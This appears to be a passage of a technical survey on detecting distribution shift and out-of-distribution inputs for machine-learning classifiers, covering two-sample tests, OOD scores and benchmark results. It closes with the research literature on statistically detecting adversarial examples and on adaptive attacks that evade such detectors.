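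*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that the method cannot use the full sample to calculate the statistic, and that counting right and wrong answers is a coarse measure with low power. The analyst also has to train a new classifier for every new test set.

The domain classifier makes the fifth step of the procedure easy. It gives each image a probability of belonging to the test set, so the analyst can look at the images with the highest probabilities. If they are all night scenes, the nature of the shift is clear. Rabanser and colleagues also tried to find the images responsible for a significant KS or MMD result by checking which ones raised the p-value most when removed, but the results were unremarkable.

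### Comparing the model's outputs

The model under study can be used to detect a difference between the training and test sets without any extra training. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) calls this method black-box shift detection because it needs only the model's predictions. The paper opens with the example of a pneumonia classifier that gives a positive result for 0.1% of patients in one season and 5% in another. Since the model is the same in both seasons, the X-rays must have changed.

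Under label shift, this comparison can do more than reveal that something has changed. The images within each class look the same as before, so the model makes the same mistakes at the same rates. If ŷ is the predicted class, then

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ | y) q(y)

Suppose the sign classifier labels 90% of stop signs and 20% of give-way signs as "stop". When the two signs are equally common, it predicts "stop" for 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 55% of the signs. If it predicts "stop" for 83% of a new, unlabelled set, the true share s of stop signs must satisfy 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.83, so s is 90%.

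The calculation fails if the classifier predicts "stop" for 60% of the examples of each sign, because 60% of its predictions are then "stop" whatever the mixture of signs. In general, the method requires an invertible confusion matrix, the table of how often the classifier predicts each class for each true class. It also requires the training data to include every class in the test data. When these conditions and the label-shift assumption hold, Lipton and colleagues prove that the classifier's outputs have the same distribution in the training and test sets exactly when the class frequencies are the same.

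They tested the method on MNIST by removing some fives from part of the data. With no shift, the false-alarm rate was correct. With half the fives removed, comparing outputs had more power than a kernel test on the images, and power rose as they trained the classifier longer.

For other kinds of shift, the guarantee holds in only one direction. If the outputs differ, the inputs must differ, since a fixed model gives the same outputs for the same inputs. But the inputs can change without changing the distribution of outputs. For example, a model might start to misread stop signs as give-way signs exactly as often as it makes the opposite mistake, so that it predicts each sign as often as before but is less accurate.

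### How often the tests detect a shift

Rabanser and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of these methods on modern image classifiers. They left the validation images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 unchanged and altered the test images in ten ways, in most cases changing 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. They tried samples of 10 to 10,000 test images with a 5% false-alarm rate, and repeated each test on five random splits. The table gives the share of all these simulated shifts that each method detected.

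| Representation | Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | KS with Bonferroni | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | KS with Bonferroni | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Predicted classes | Chi-squared test of the class counts | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier's answers | Binomial | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Output of an untrained compression network | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
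| Class probabilities | MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | Not run |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | Not run |

The KS test on class probabilities did best overall. Detection was much worse when the test used only the predicted class, which discards the model's confidence. The domain classifier was nearly useless with few images but caught up with larger samples.

The kind of shift mattered as much as the method. The next table shows results for the best KS method (class probabilities) and the best MMD method (the untrained compression network), averaged across the different proportions of images changed.

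| Shift | KS, 100 images | KS, 1,000 images | KS, 10,000 images | MMD, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small random noise | 3% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Medium random noise | 13% | 23% | 37% | 30% |
| Large random noise | 63% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Small rotations, movements and zooms | 30% | 70% | 93% | 63% |
| Medium rotations, movements and zooms | 67% | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| Large rotations, movements and zooms | 70% | 97% | 100% | 87% |
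| Adversarial examples | 43% | 83% | 90% | 40% |
| Some or all images of one class removed | 7% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Medium rotations, movements and zooms, with images of one class removed | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Medium rotations, movements and zooms, with only one class left | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Rabanser and colleagues made the adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the model's loss. The choice of representation is especially important for detecting these examples, because the attack hardly changes the distribution of each pixel but is designed to change the model's outputs. Tests on the outputs are therefore more likely to detect the shift than tests on raw pixels. When Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, their detection rates were within 0.03 to 0.05 of the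 original ones on average. With raw pixels and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, their KS tests detected none of the adversarial shifts and MMD detected 7%.

An attacker who knows about the detector could make the altered images produce a normal mix of outputs. Rabanser and colleagues warn that their procedure is not a defence against such attacks, and other researchers have built tests specifically for adversarial inputs.

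Shifts that affect only a few inputs are hard to detect. With 10% of the images changed, the KS test on class probabilities detected 25% of shifts from 100 images and 54% from 1,000. With all the images changed, it detected 64% and 84%. Much of this difference follows from how the KS statistic is calculated. If a tenth of the test images come from another distribution with cumulative curve G, then F_q = 0.9F_p + 0.1G, so the gap between F_p and F_q is a tenth of the gap between F_p and G and can never exceed 0.1, however strange the changed images are. In the example with ten classes and 500 images per side, the test requires a gap of 0.11, so it would detect such a shift only if sampling noise widened the gap. Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for individual outliers in these cases.

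These shifts were all artificial, whereas *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) used separately collected sets of aerial photographs. Three networks scored about 98% on held-out images from the collection they had trained on, and between 84% and 93% on two other collections. Detection generally improved as the sample size rose from 16 to 32 and 64 images, but the best test depended on the network and the collection. In one setting, the Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between the cumulative curves instead of taking the largest gap, did well with just 16 images.

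### Matching the test to the size of the change

A shift may also be too fine for a test to detect. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, proved a limit for tests that compare moments, which are averages of products of the features. Means are moments of order 1, and variances and correlations are of order 2. Suppose the data fit inside a ball of radius 1, and the change is a cluster or gap of size ε that involves a share f of the data. A test based on moments can guarantee to detect it only if it uses moments up to order N, where

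N ≥ ln(1/f) / (2ε)

For 5% of the data, the order N must be at least 3 for a size of 0.5 and at least 15 for a size of 0.1, so comparing means and correlations offers no guarantee. The formula gives only a minimum order, which may not be enough. It does not apply to MMD with the kernel described above, which is not limited to a fixed order.

Kaleche's work suggests that MMD's bandwidth should be about as large as the change. Kaleche tested this on text embeddings, which are a model's features for passages of text, by replacing a small share of each sample with a tight cluster of known size. Across 26 measurements, the best bandwidth was typically 1.12 times the cluster's size, and the middle half of the results fell between 1.01 and 1.52 times.

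Analysts usually set the bandwidth to the median distance between points, as *Failing Loudly* did, but this can be far too large. In another experiment, Kaleche reduced the variety of the texts in a sample while keeping the mean and covariance of their embeddings the same. With the median bandwidth, MMD ranked a random changed sample above a random unchanged one 60% of the time (an AUROC of 0.60), where chance is 50%. With a quarter of that bandwidth or less, the AUROC was 1.00. The MMD results in *Failing Loudly* may therefore understate what the method can do, although nobody has shown this for the images used there.

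The analyst rarely knows the size of the change in advance. Kaleche's method for estimating it from the data gave values 1.6 to 3 times too large. A simpler solution is to run MMD with several bandwidths and correct for the number of tests. Kaleche's experiments used only text, in samples of 200, so the factor of 1.12 may not hold for images.

### Identifying the kind of shift

Correcting for a label shift can make a model less accurate if the cause is a covariate shift. When a hospital sees more cases of a disease, adjusting the model's probabilities to the new frequency may be enough. If a new scanner has made healthy lungs look cloudier, the model may also predict disease more often, and the same adjustment would add to its errors.

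Roschewitz and colleagues developed a method for telling these cases apart without labels. They used chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, and simulated shifts by changing the test set's disease prevalence, mix of scanner types or proportion of female patients. They first compared two shift detectors, the KS test on the model's class probabilities and MMD on the features of a separate network trained on images without labels.

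The output test was better at detecting changes in disease frequency. The feature tests found fewer than half of these changes on average, even with large samples. However, the feature tests were better at detecting covariate shifts. The output test found fewer than 5% of the changes in the proportion of women in the chest X-ray data. With 250 breast examinations, it found only 25% of the scanner changes, while most of the feature tests found at least 80%. The strong result for class probabilities in *Failing Loudly* therefore depends on the shifts chosen, many of which directly affected what the classifier had to recognise.

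The combined method runs both tests and applies the Bonferroni correction to all the p-values together. If there is a shift, it estimates the class frequencies in the test set from the model's outputs, using a refined version of the stop-sign calculation above. It then resamples the reference set to match those frequencies and repeats the tests.

| Feature test after resampling | Output test | Conclusion |
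|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | Not needed | Label shift |
| Significant difference | Significant before resampling but not after | Both label shift and covariate shift |
| Significant difference | Any other result | Covariate shift |

The method correctly identified 85% of label shifts with 500 test images and 95% with 1,000. It identified 89% of scanner shifts with 500 images, or 250 examinations for the mammograms. Mixed shifts were harder to identify. The method got 85% of them right with 1,000 images, but only about 75% in PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays. The false alarm rate stayed near 5%, except on the mammograms, where it was somewhat higher.

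These results do not remove the basic ambiguity between label shift and covariate shift. The method attributes a shift to class frequencies whenever a change in them can explain the difference in features, so it would misclassify a covariate shift that looked like such a change. It has no category for outcome shift, and it cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population. The researchers also built the shifts in the experiments to fit one of the three categories.

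### Significant differences that do no harm

A two-sample test responds to any change in the inputs, but only some changes affect accuracy. Let M be the set of inputs the model gets wrong. If the right label for each input stays the same, the model's error rate is p(M) on the training distribution and q(M) on the test distribution. Accuracy falls only if the shift makes inputs in M more common. If the sign classifier is equally accurate by day and by night, doubling the share of night photographs clearly shifts the inputs but doesn't reduce accuracy.

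Rabanser and colleagues detected a difference between MNIST's standard training and test sets, which are supposed to come from the same source. The images that the domain classifier ranked highest included many sixes. On average, the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, while those in the test set were more open and centred. A separate KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the difference did not harm the digit classifier.

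To check whether a shift harmed accuracy, the researchers had the domain classifier pick the images it was most confident came from the test set, obtained correct labels for them, and measured the original model's accuracy on them. For example, they trained a model on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs from the other side. The tests detected the shift, but it did not affect accuracy. They report needing 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were test images.

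A model's accuracy on the most unusual images can differ from its accuracy on the whole test set. Suppose the sign classifier scores 95% on ordinary photographs and 60% on the top-ranked ones, which are all taken in fog. If fog affects a tenth of the test set, overall accuracy falls by 0.1 × (95 − 60) = 3.5 percentage points. To measure how much each shift lowers overall accuracy, we also need labels for a sample of the rest of the set. The check can also miss harm entirely if the model fails on images that the domain classifier ranks as ordinary.

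Harmless shifts often trigger alarms. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 14 shifts, using models that classify table rows by reading labelled examples, without retraining. Accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points in seven cases, and the researchers classed the other seven as harmless. With batches of 128 examples, MMD raised an alarm for an average of 94% of batches from harmful shifts and 83% of those from harmless ones. The KS test on class probabilities averaged 88% and 53%. In one harmless case, which used census records, accuracy was 9.4 points higher on the shifted data, yet both methods raised an alarm every time.

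Some newer tests detect harmful shifts without using labels from the test set. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) explains that one such test, Detectron, trains a second model to disagree with the deployed one on the new data. If the second model disagrees much more than it would on data from the training distribution, the test classifies the shift as harmful. The idea is that the training data constrain predictions less on unfamiliar inputs, so the models can disagree more there.

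Nguyen and colleagues proposed a related method that briefly retrains the last part of the model to change its answers on the new batch while keeping its answers correct on some known examples. The method raises an alarm if this is unusually easy. With the better of two models, it detected an average of 95% of the harmful batches but also raised alarms on 43% of the harmless ones. The researchers had used known shifted data to tune it. They argue that no monitor based on features alone can perfectly separate harmful batches from harmless ones, because it cannot determine which inputs belong to M.

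A significant result also doesn't show whether the population has changed or the software has a fault, as in the earlier Fahrenheit example. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, argue that the analyst needs to know the cause in order to estimate the effect on the model and the benefit of a repair.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

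A test may miss a difference because the sample is too small, as in the earlier example with 20 photographs. It may also miss one because the representation omits what changed, as with the chest X-rays where the output test missed nearly every change in the proportion of women.

A model can be unreliable even when a test correctly finds no shift. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) points out that training and test data can come from the same distribution and still include many rare situations, each with too few training examples. If 20% of the signs on real roads belong to types that appear only once or twice in the training set, about 20% of the signs in a fresh test set will belong to those types too. A two-sample test would correctly find no difference, but the model might misread most of these rare signs.

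To interpret a non-significant result, an analyst can simulate shifts that would matter and measure how often the test detects them. For example, the analyst could replace 10% of a held-out sample with night photographs, run the test, and repeat this 200 times with different random samples. If the test detects the change in only 60 of the 200, its power against that shift is about 30%, and a non-significant result on the real test set is weak evidence that no such shift has occurred. The simulated samples must be the same size as the real one, and the analyst should choose the test before seeing the real result.

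## Finding single inputs that do not fit the training data

A two-sample test gives one result for a whole set. If a tenth of the test photographs show foreign signs, a significant result does not show which ones. An out-of-distribution (OOD) score gives each input a number, so an analyst can look at the strangest inputs first, measure the model's accuracy on them separately, or pass them to a person. The domain classifier described earlier also ranks inputs, but it must be trained on a batch of test data. Most OOD scores need only a trained model and its training data, so they can be computed for a single new photograph.

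### Five common scores

A classifier computes a list of features f(x) for an input x, then a number z_k, called a logit, for each class k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). For each score below, a higher value means a more unusual input.

The simplest uses the maximum softmax probability:

s(x) = 1 − max_k p_k

It measures how unsure the model is about which known class to choose. The energy score uses the same logits without turning them into probabilities:

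E(x) = −ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

Suppose the sign classifier gives one photograph logits of 10 for "stop" and 5 for "give way", and another photograph 4 and −1. The maximum probability is 99.3% for both, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. The energies are about −10 and −4, so the second photograph looks more unusual. The energy score also measures how strongly the input activates the known classes overall.

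The Mahalanobis distance works on the features:

s(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature list of class c in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how features vary around these averages. If the features have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a distance of 2 units from the average adds 2²/4 = 1 to the score in the first direction and 2²/0.25 = 16 in the second.

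The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an input's feature vector to that of its k-th closest training example, s(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x₍k₎)‖, usually after scaling every feature vector to length 1. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it requires no assumption about the shape of each class's cluster, but the analyst has to store and search the training features.

An isolation forest needs no classifier and can run on the columns of an ordinary table. The algorithm takes a random sample of n training examples, picks a random column and a random cut-off, splits the sample there, and repeats this until each example is alone. Unusual inputs tend to end up alone after a few cuts. If h is the average number of cuts over many such trees, then

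s(x) = 2^(−h/c(n)), where c(n) ≈ 2(ln(n − 1) + 0.577) − 2(n − 1)/n

The constant c(n) is the expected number of cuts for a typical input, about 10.2 for a sample of 256. An input that needs 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that needs 4 scores 0.76.

Analysts can also use these scores to find outliers within the training set, but adversarial examples need tests of their own.

### Setting a threshold

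To turn a score into a decision, the analyst computes it for a reference set of held-out data and chooses a threshold that 5% of those inputs exceed. The detector then flags any new input above the threshold as OOD. This sets the false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary inputs flagged, at about 5% without requiring any OOD examples. The reference set has to be reasonably large, because with only 100 photographs the threshold depends on the five highest scores, and the true false-alarm rate could easily be 2% or 9%.

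The share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that the detector catches depends on the inputs, so it is unknown until some arrive, and it can be low. Li and colleagues took 14 models trained or fine-tuned to recognise ImageNet's classes and tested them on three sets of OOD images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet photographs, the softmax score also accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average.

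AUROC measures how often a detector scores an OOD input above an ordinary one, without fixing a threshold. Suppose two OOD photographs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When each OOD photograph is paired with each ordinary one, the OOD photograph scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank ordinary inputs as more unusual than OOD ones. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, two detectors with the same value can perform very differently at the threshold an analyst uses. AUROC also does not reflect how rare OOD inputs are.

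### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and falsely flags 5% of ordinary ones, and 1% of inputs are OOD. Among 10,000 photographs, 100 are OOD and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 flagged photographs, or 16%, are OOD, about one in six. In general, if a share π of inputs is OOD, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is a, then

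share of flags that are OOD = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

If 10% of inputs were OOD, about 68% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Li and colleagues measured an average detection rate of 33.5% for the softmax score. At that rate, with 1% of inputs OOD, only about one flag in sixteen would be correct. For half the flags to be correct when 1% of inputs are OOD, even the detector that catches 95% of OOD inputs would need a false-alarm rate just below 1%.

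The number of flags can be informative even when each flag is unreliable. In the first example, the detector flagged 590 of the 10,000 photographs, while about 500 would be expected if none were OOD. If the photographs are independent and the threshold is set accurately, chance alone would rarely produce such an excess. The excess is then good evidence that the test set contains something new, but the analyst has to look through the flagged photographs to find it.

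### Benchmark results for new classes

Researchers disagree about what a detector should flag. *COOkeD* (2025) argues that it should flag only new classes, because a classifier ought to recognise a known class in a different style or light. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, argue that detecting a changed appearance can be just as important in medicine, where training data are often too scarce to make a model robust to such changes. Flagging a stop sign at night is wrong by the first standard but right by the second, so results for new classes and for changed appearance should be reported separately.

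*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 scores for detecting inputs from new classes on 56 ResNet-50 networks, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. The eight out-of-distribution sets ranged from objects similar to ImageNet's classes to handwritten digits and simulated sensor faults. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.88, and GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers, had 0.90.

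No score was best for every model, so a published ranking of detectors may not hold for a model trained differently. A more accurate model also did not always make detection easier. One model trained with AugMix, a way of distorting training images, had an accuracy of 77.6% and an average AUROC of 0.90 across all the scores. Another, trained with a newer recipe, had an accuracy of 80.9% but an average AUROC of only 0.74. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that strong regularisation, training techniques that discourage overfitting, compresses the features and makes known and new classes overlap more. New classes that resembled the known ones were the hardest to detect.

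The ranking was different on medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues trained classifiers on microscope images of tissue, brain scans, and video frames from gallbladder operations. The table shows the AUROC for changes in appearance and for what they call near-OOD data. Near-OOD data mostly contain new content, such as another cancer or surgical instrument, and often differ in appearance too.

| Score | Tissue, other scanners | Tissue, near-OOD | Surgery, smoke | Surgery, near-OOD | Brain, other scanner or type of MRI | Brain, near-OOD |
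|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Energy | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The feature-based scores did better, whereas scores based on logits or probabilities tend to do better on natural photographs. Some values are far below chance because the classifier was more confident on unfamiliar images. Among instruments it labelled as graspers, its average confidence was 79% for those from the kind of operation it was trained on and 94% for those from robotic kidney operations on pigs.

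One method did much better than those in the table, with an average near-OOD AUROC of 0.96. It combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers, but it uses OOD examples to weight the layers. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading, because the method relies heavily on changes in appearance. It did much worse on a different type of cell imaged at the same institution with the same scanner.

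### Benchmark results for changed appearance

Gabetni and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning*, tested scores on images of known classes whose appearance had changed. They used features from a vision transformer, a common type of image network. The last row shows a classifier they trained on labelled examples of both the original and the changed images. An ordinary detector does not have these labelled examples.

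| Score | ImageNet-V2 (newer photographs) | GenImage (AI-generated images) | ImageNet-C (noise, blur and other damage) | ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Energy | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Isolation forest | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
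| Classifier with labelled examples | 0.97 | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 | 0.98 |

The small differences between scores may not mean much, because another nearest-neighbour run in the same paper gave 0.87 for ImageNet-C and 0.63 for ImageNet-R. But all five scores were close to chance on the newer photographs, even though CLIP was nine percentage points less accurate on them than on the standard photographs in the comparison described earlier. A set of images can therefore be harder for a model without any single image looking unusual to a detector.

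The choice of layer matters too. Gabetni and colleagues found that the middle layers best separated the original images from the changed ones. The last layers are specialised for telling classes apart, and training tends to make them less sensitive to differences in appearance that do not affect the class.

A detector meant only for new classes can instead raise false alarms when a known class changes in appearance. *OpenEarthSensing* (2025) found that detectors often did this with satellite images, labelling known classes as OOD. For the sign classifier, an analyst should therefore test the detector separately on foreign signs by day, familiar signs at night, and foreign signs at night.

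### The argument that the scores measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas will not solve these problems. OOD detection is meant to establish whether an input came from a different distribution, but the softmax and energy scores measure how the model responds to its known classes, and the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores measure how far the input's features are from those of the training data. These quantities can stay the same even when an input comes from a different distribution.

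Their clearest example is a network trained on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. The researchers used dogs as the OOD class. Telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks does not require features that separate cats from dogs, and the network's features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. A smaller network trained only on cars and trucks confidently classified dogs as trucks.

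Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the features, using four networks trained on ImageNet and three OOD sets. For each combination of network and OOD set, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ImageNet and OOD images, then tested it on held-out images. They call this classifier an oracle because its training data includes examples of the OOD images it must detect. Even the oracle could not fully separate the hardest OOD set from ImageNet, and the researchers treat its remaining error as irreducible for any score based on those features. However, this limit applies to linear classifiers, and a more flexible one might separate the images better.

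In a second experiment, the researchers measured the harm from irrelevant features. They reduced the features to the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions in which the combined ImageNet and OOD data varied most, and kept the number that gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

Extra features can hide a large difference in the one feature that distinguishes an OOD input. Suppose a network has 768 independent, normally distributed features. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary input from its class average then has a standard deviation of √(2 × 768), or about 39. If an OOD input is shifted by five standard deviations in just one feature, its expected squared distance is only 25 higher, which is easily lost in that variation. With 32 features including the relevant one, the standard deviation is 8, so an increase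 of 25 stands out.

However, the researchers needed out-of-distribution (OOD) examples to choose the directions. The directions that worked best for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so an analyst who does not know what kind of OOD inputs to expect cannot choose the directions in advance.

Scores based on confidence can also fail because an ordinary photograph can be ambiguous. Models are less certain about ImageNet images that show several objects, and when Li and colleagues compared these images with OOD ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Models can also be confident about OOD inputs. They often classified a set of striped textures with high confidence, and none of the scores based on logits did much better than chance on it. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on its own test data, but at the usual threshold, four such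 scores accepted at least 95% of examples from a different collection, which is no better than chance.

### Proposed repairs and their limits

One proposed method combines confidence with distance in feature space. Li and colleagues found that this helped on textures but not consistently on other datasets. The combination cannot help when the known and new classes have the same features, because the model computes its logits from those features.

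Outlier exposure trains the model to be uncertain on a collection of out-of-distribution images. In experiments, it improved detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits. But it also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed, which is the kind of failure a robustness analysis is usually meant to prevent.

Developers can also add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

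Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate the uncertainty in a model's learned parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even if some test classes are still missing from it. In an experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made one such method worse at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

Larger models trained on more data are better at detecting OOD images. On the hardest OOD set, the softmax score accepted 83% of OOD images with a small network and 56% with the largest one tested. But even with the largest model, the oracle's error was above 5%, and the best ordinary score did much worse than the oracle. Some apparent progress can also come from pretraining data that already contain the supposedly new classes.

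The last proposal is to model the training distribution directly and flag inputs that are improbable under it. Li and colleagues object that the odds of an input being OOD depend on p(x | OOD)/p(x), and the training data provide only the denominator. In their example, each input is a single number. Ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring inputs by their true improbability under the training distribution gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model whose mean is far below 0 gives 0.92, because it assigns lower probability to larger numbers and the OOD inputs tend to be larger. If the OOD inputs had a mean of −2, the same model would do much worse than chance.

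### Replies and related evidence

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) responds to Li and colleagues and calls the two sets of findings complementary. Balachandran tested a detector for scanned documents with memos as the out-of-distribution (OOD) class and found an AUROC of 0.326, but the model had trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them. After retraining without memos, the AUROC was 0.911. Some poor results therefore come from faulty benchmarks, which better detectors would not fix.

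When a benchmark has this fault, a classifier trained on labelled examples separates the supposed OOD class almost perfectly, but every ordinary OOD score has an AUROC below 0.65. In controlled tests, checking for this pattern caught 18 of 20 faulty benchmarks and wrongly flagged one of 32 sound ones.

Correcting the benchmark did not remove the gap that Li and colleagues describe. In 19 sound settings, a linear classifier with labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no ordinary detector matched it. *MOOD* (2026) found a similar gap for models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, the median AUROC of every ordinary detector was within 0.01 of chance, while classifiers with labelled examples came close to 1 in several settings. In 111 of the 264 settings, the model's average error was no larger on OOD data than on in-distribution data, so even a perfect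 detector would have flagged inputs that did not raise the average error.

The evidence supports Li and colleagues' main claim that no score computed from a classifier is guaranteed to find inputs from a new distribution. Still, the best scores reached AUROCs near 0.9 on common benchmarks, and a score that is poor at detecting new distributions may be good at finding errors. Krumpl and colleagues found that the softmax score separated correct from incorrect answers on known classes with an AUROC of 0.85, while GRAM's AUROC was 0.50, which is chance. The softmax score is therefore a better starting point for finding probable mistakes, while GRAM is a better choice for finding new classes.

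With a complete test set, the analyst can also avoid part of the problem by using the unlabelled test inputs to learn which features have changed. Gabetni and colleagues propose a method that starts with a few dozen examples treated as original and a few dozen treated as changed. It repeatedly adds similar images to each group, then trains a classifier to tell the groups apart. On the newer ImageNet photographs, it reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with less than 0.60 for the scores in the table. But it was sensitive to its starting examples, and the AUROC fell to 0.50 when it began with 100 instead of 30 or 50.

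The detector's learned features were also specific to one kind of change, as expected from Li and colleagues' argument. When trained on damaged images, the detector had an average AUROC of only 0.64 on the other three sets. An analyst who uses this method should retrain the detector for each new test set and check a sample of the flagged inputs by hand.

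## Detecting adversarial inputs by their statistics

An attacker tries to keep each change small, so scoring inputs one at a time may not reveal an adversarial example. But if an attacker alters fifty photographs of traffic signs in similar ways, the fifty may differ as a group from ordinary photographs, even though each one looks normal. Several researchers have therefore treated detection as a two-sample problem, in which the analyst compares a batch of incoming inputs with a reference set of clean examples (inputs that nobody has altered to mislead the model).

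How well detection works depends on what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes attackers who do not know that a detector exists, those who know its type but not its details, and those who know everything about it. An attack that uses knowledge of the detector to evade it is called an adaptive attack.

### The first tests and a stronger attack

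Grosse et al. (2017) argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. Their conclusion holds for successful attacks. A good classifier might get 1% of ordinary inputs wrong, but it gets every successful adversarial example wrong, so the two distributions cannot be the same. However, the analyst cannot observe those errors without the correct labels, so only experiments can show whether the difference can be detected from the inputs alone.

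Grosse and colleagues applied the MMD test to three kinds of raw input: MNIST digits, Android apps, and measurements of serum from people with and without breast cancer. They repeated each test on 200 random samples and counted an attack as reliably detected only if all 200 results were significant at the 5% level. Fifty adversarial examples were usually enough. On MNIST, an attack that changed only a few pixels of each digit required 100. The test could not reliably detect an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per digit, even with 500 examples.

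Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, then tried ten detectors against a stronger attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. The MMD test missed this attack even though they had not adapted it to the test. The test found no significant difference with 100 images or, on CIFAR-10, with all 10,000 test images. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that attacks of this kind defeat their approach.

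The other detectors in the study show that a good first result can be misleading. One looked for unusual patterns of variation in the pixels and worked on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner traced its success to the border pixels of the digit images, which are nearly always zero until an attack changes them. On CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference between original and adversarial images. Another detector flagged images whose features were improbable given the training data, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial version looked more probable than the original 80% of the time.

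A third detector randomly switched off parts of the network and measured how much the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They found that they had set up the attack poorly, and a revised version succeeded 98% of the time. A detector that withstands one adaptive attack may therefore fail against a better one.

The MMD test also cannot identify which inputs in a batch are adversarial. To do that, Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. When Carlini and Wagner tested this on MNIST, it caught 98.5% of examples from an attacker who was unaware of the defence. But when they attacked the retrained classifier directly, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than before.

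### Three corrections to the MMD test

In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10, blamed it on how earlier researchers had used MMD, and made three corrections.

The first was to compare the classifier's features as well as the pixels, because an attack has to change the features to change the answer. The new kernel is

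k(x, y) = [(1 − ε₀) s(x, y) + ε₀] q(x, y)

Here s is the similarity of the two images' features, q is the similarity of their pixels, and ε₀ is a number between 0 and 1. Two images get a high score only if they are alike in both respects. Because ε₀ is above zero, the pixels still count when the features are completely different. This ensures that the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

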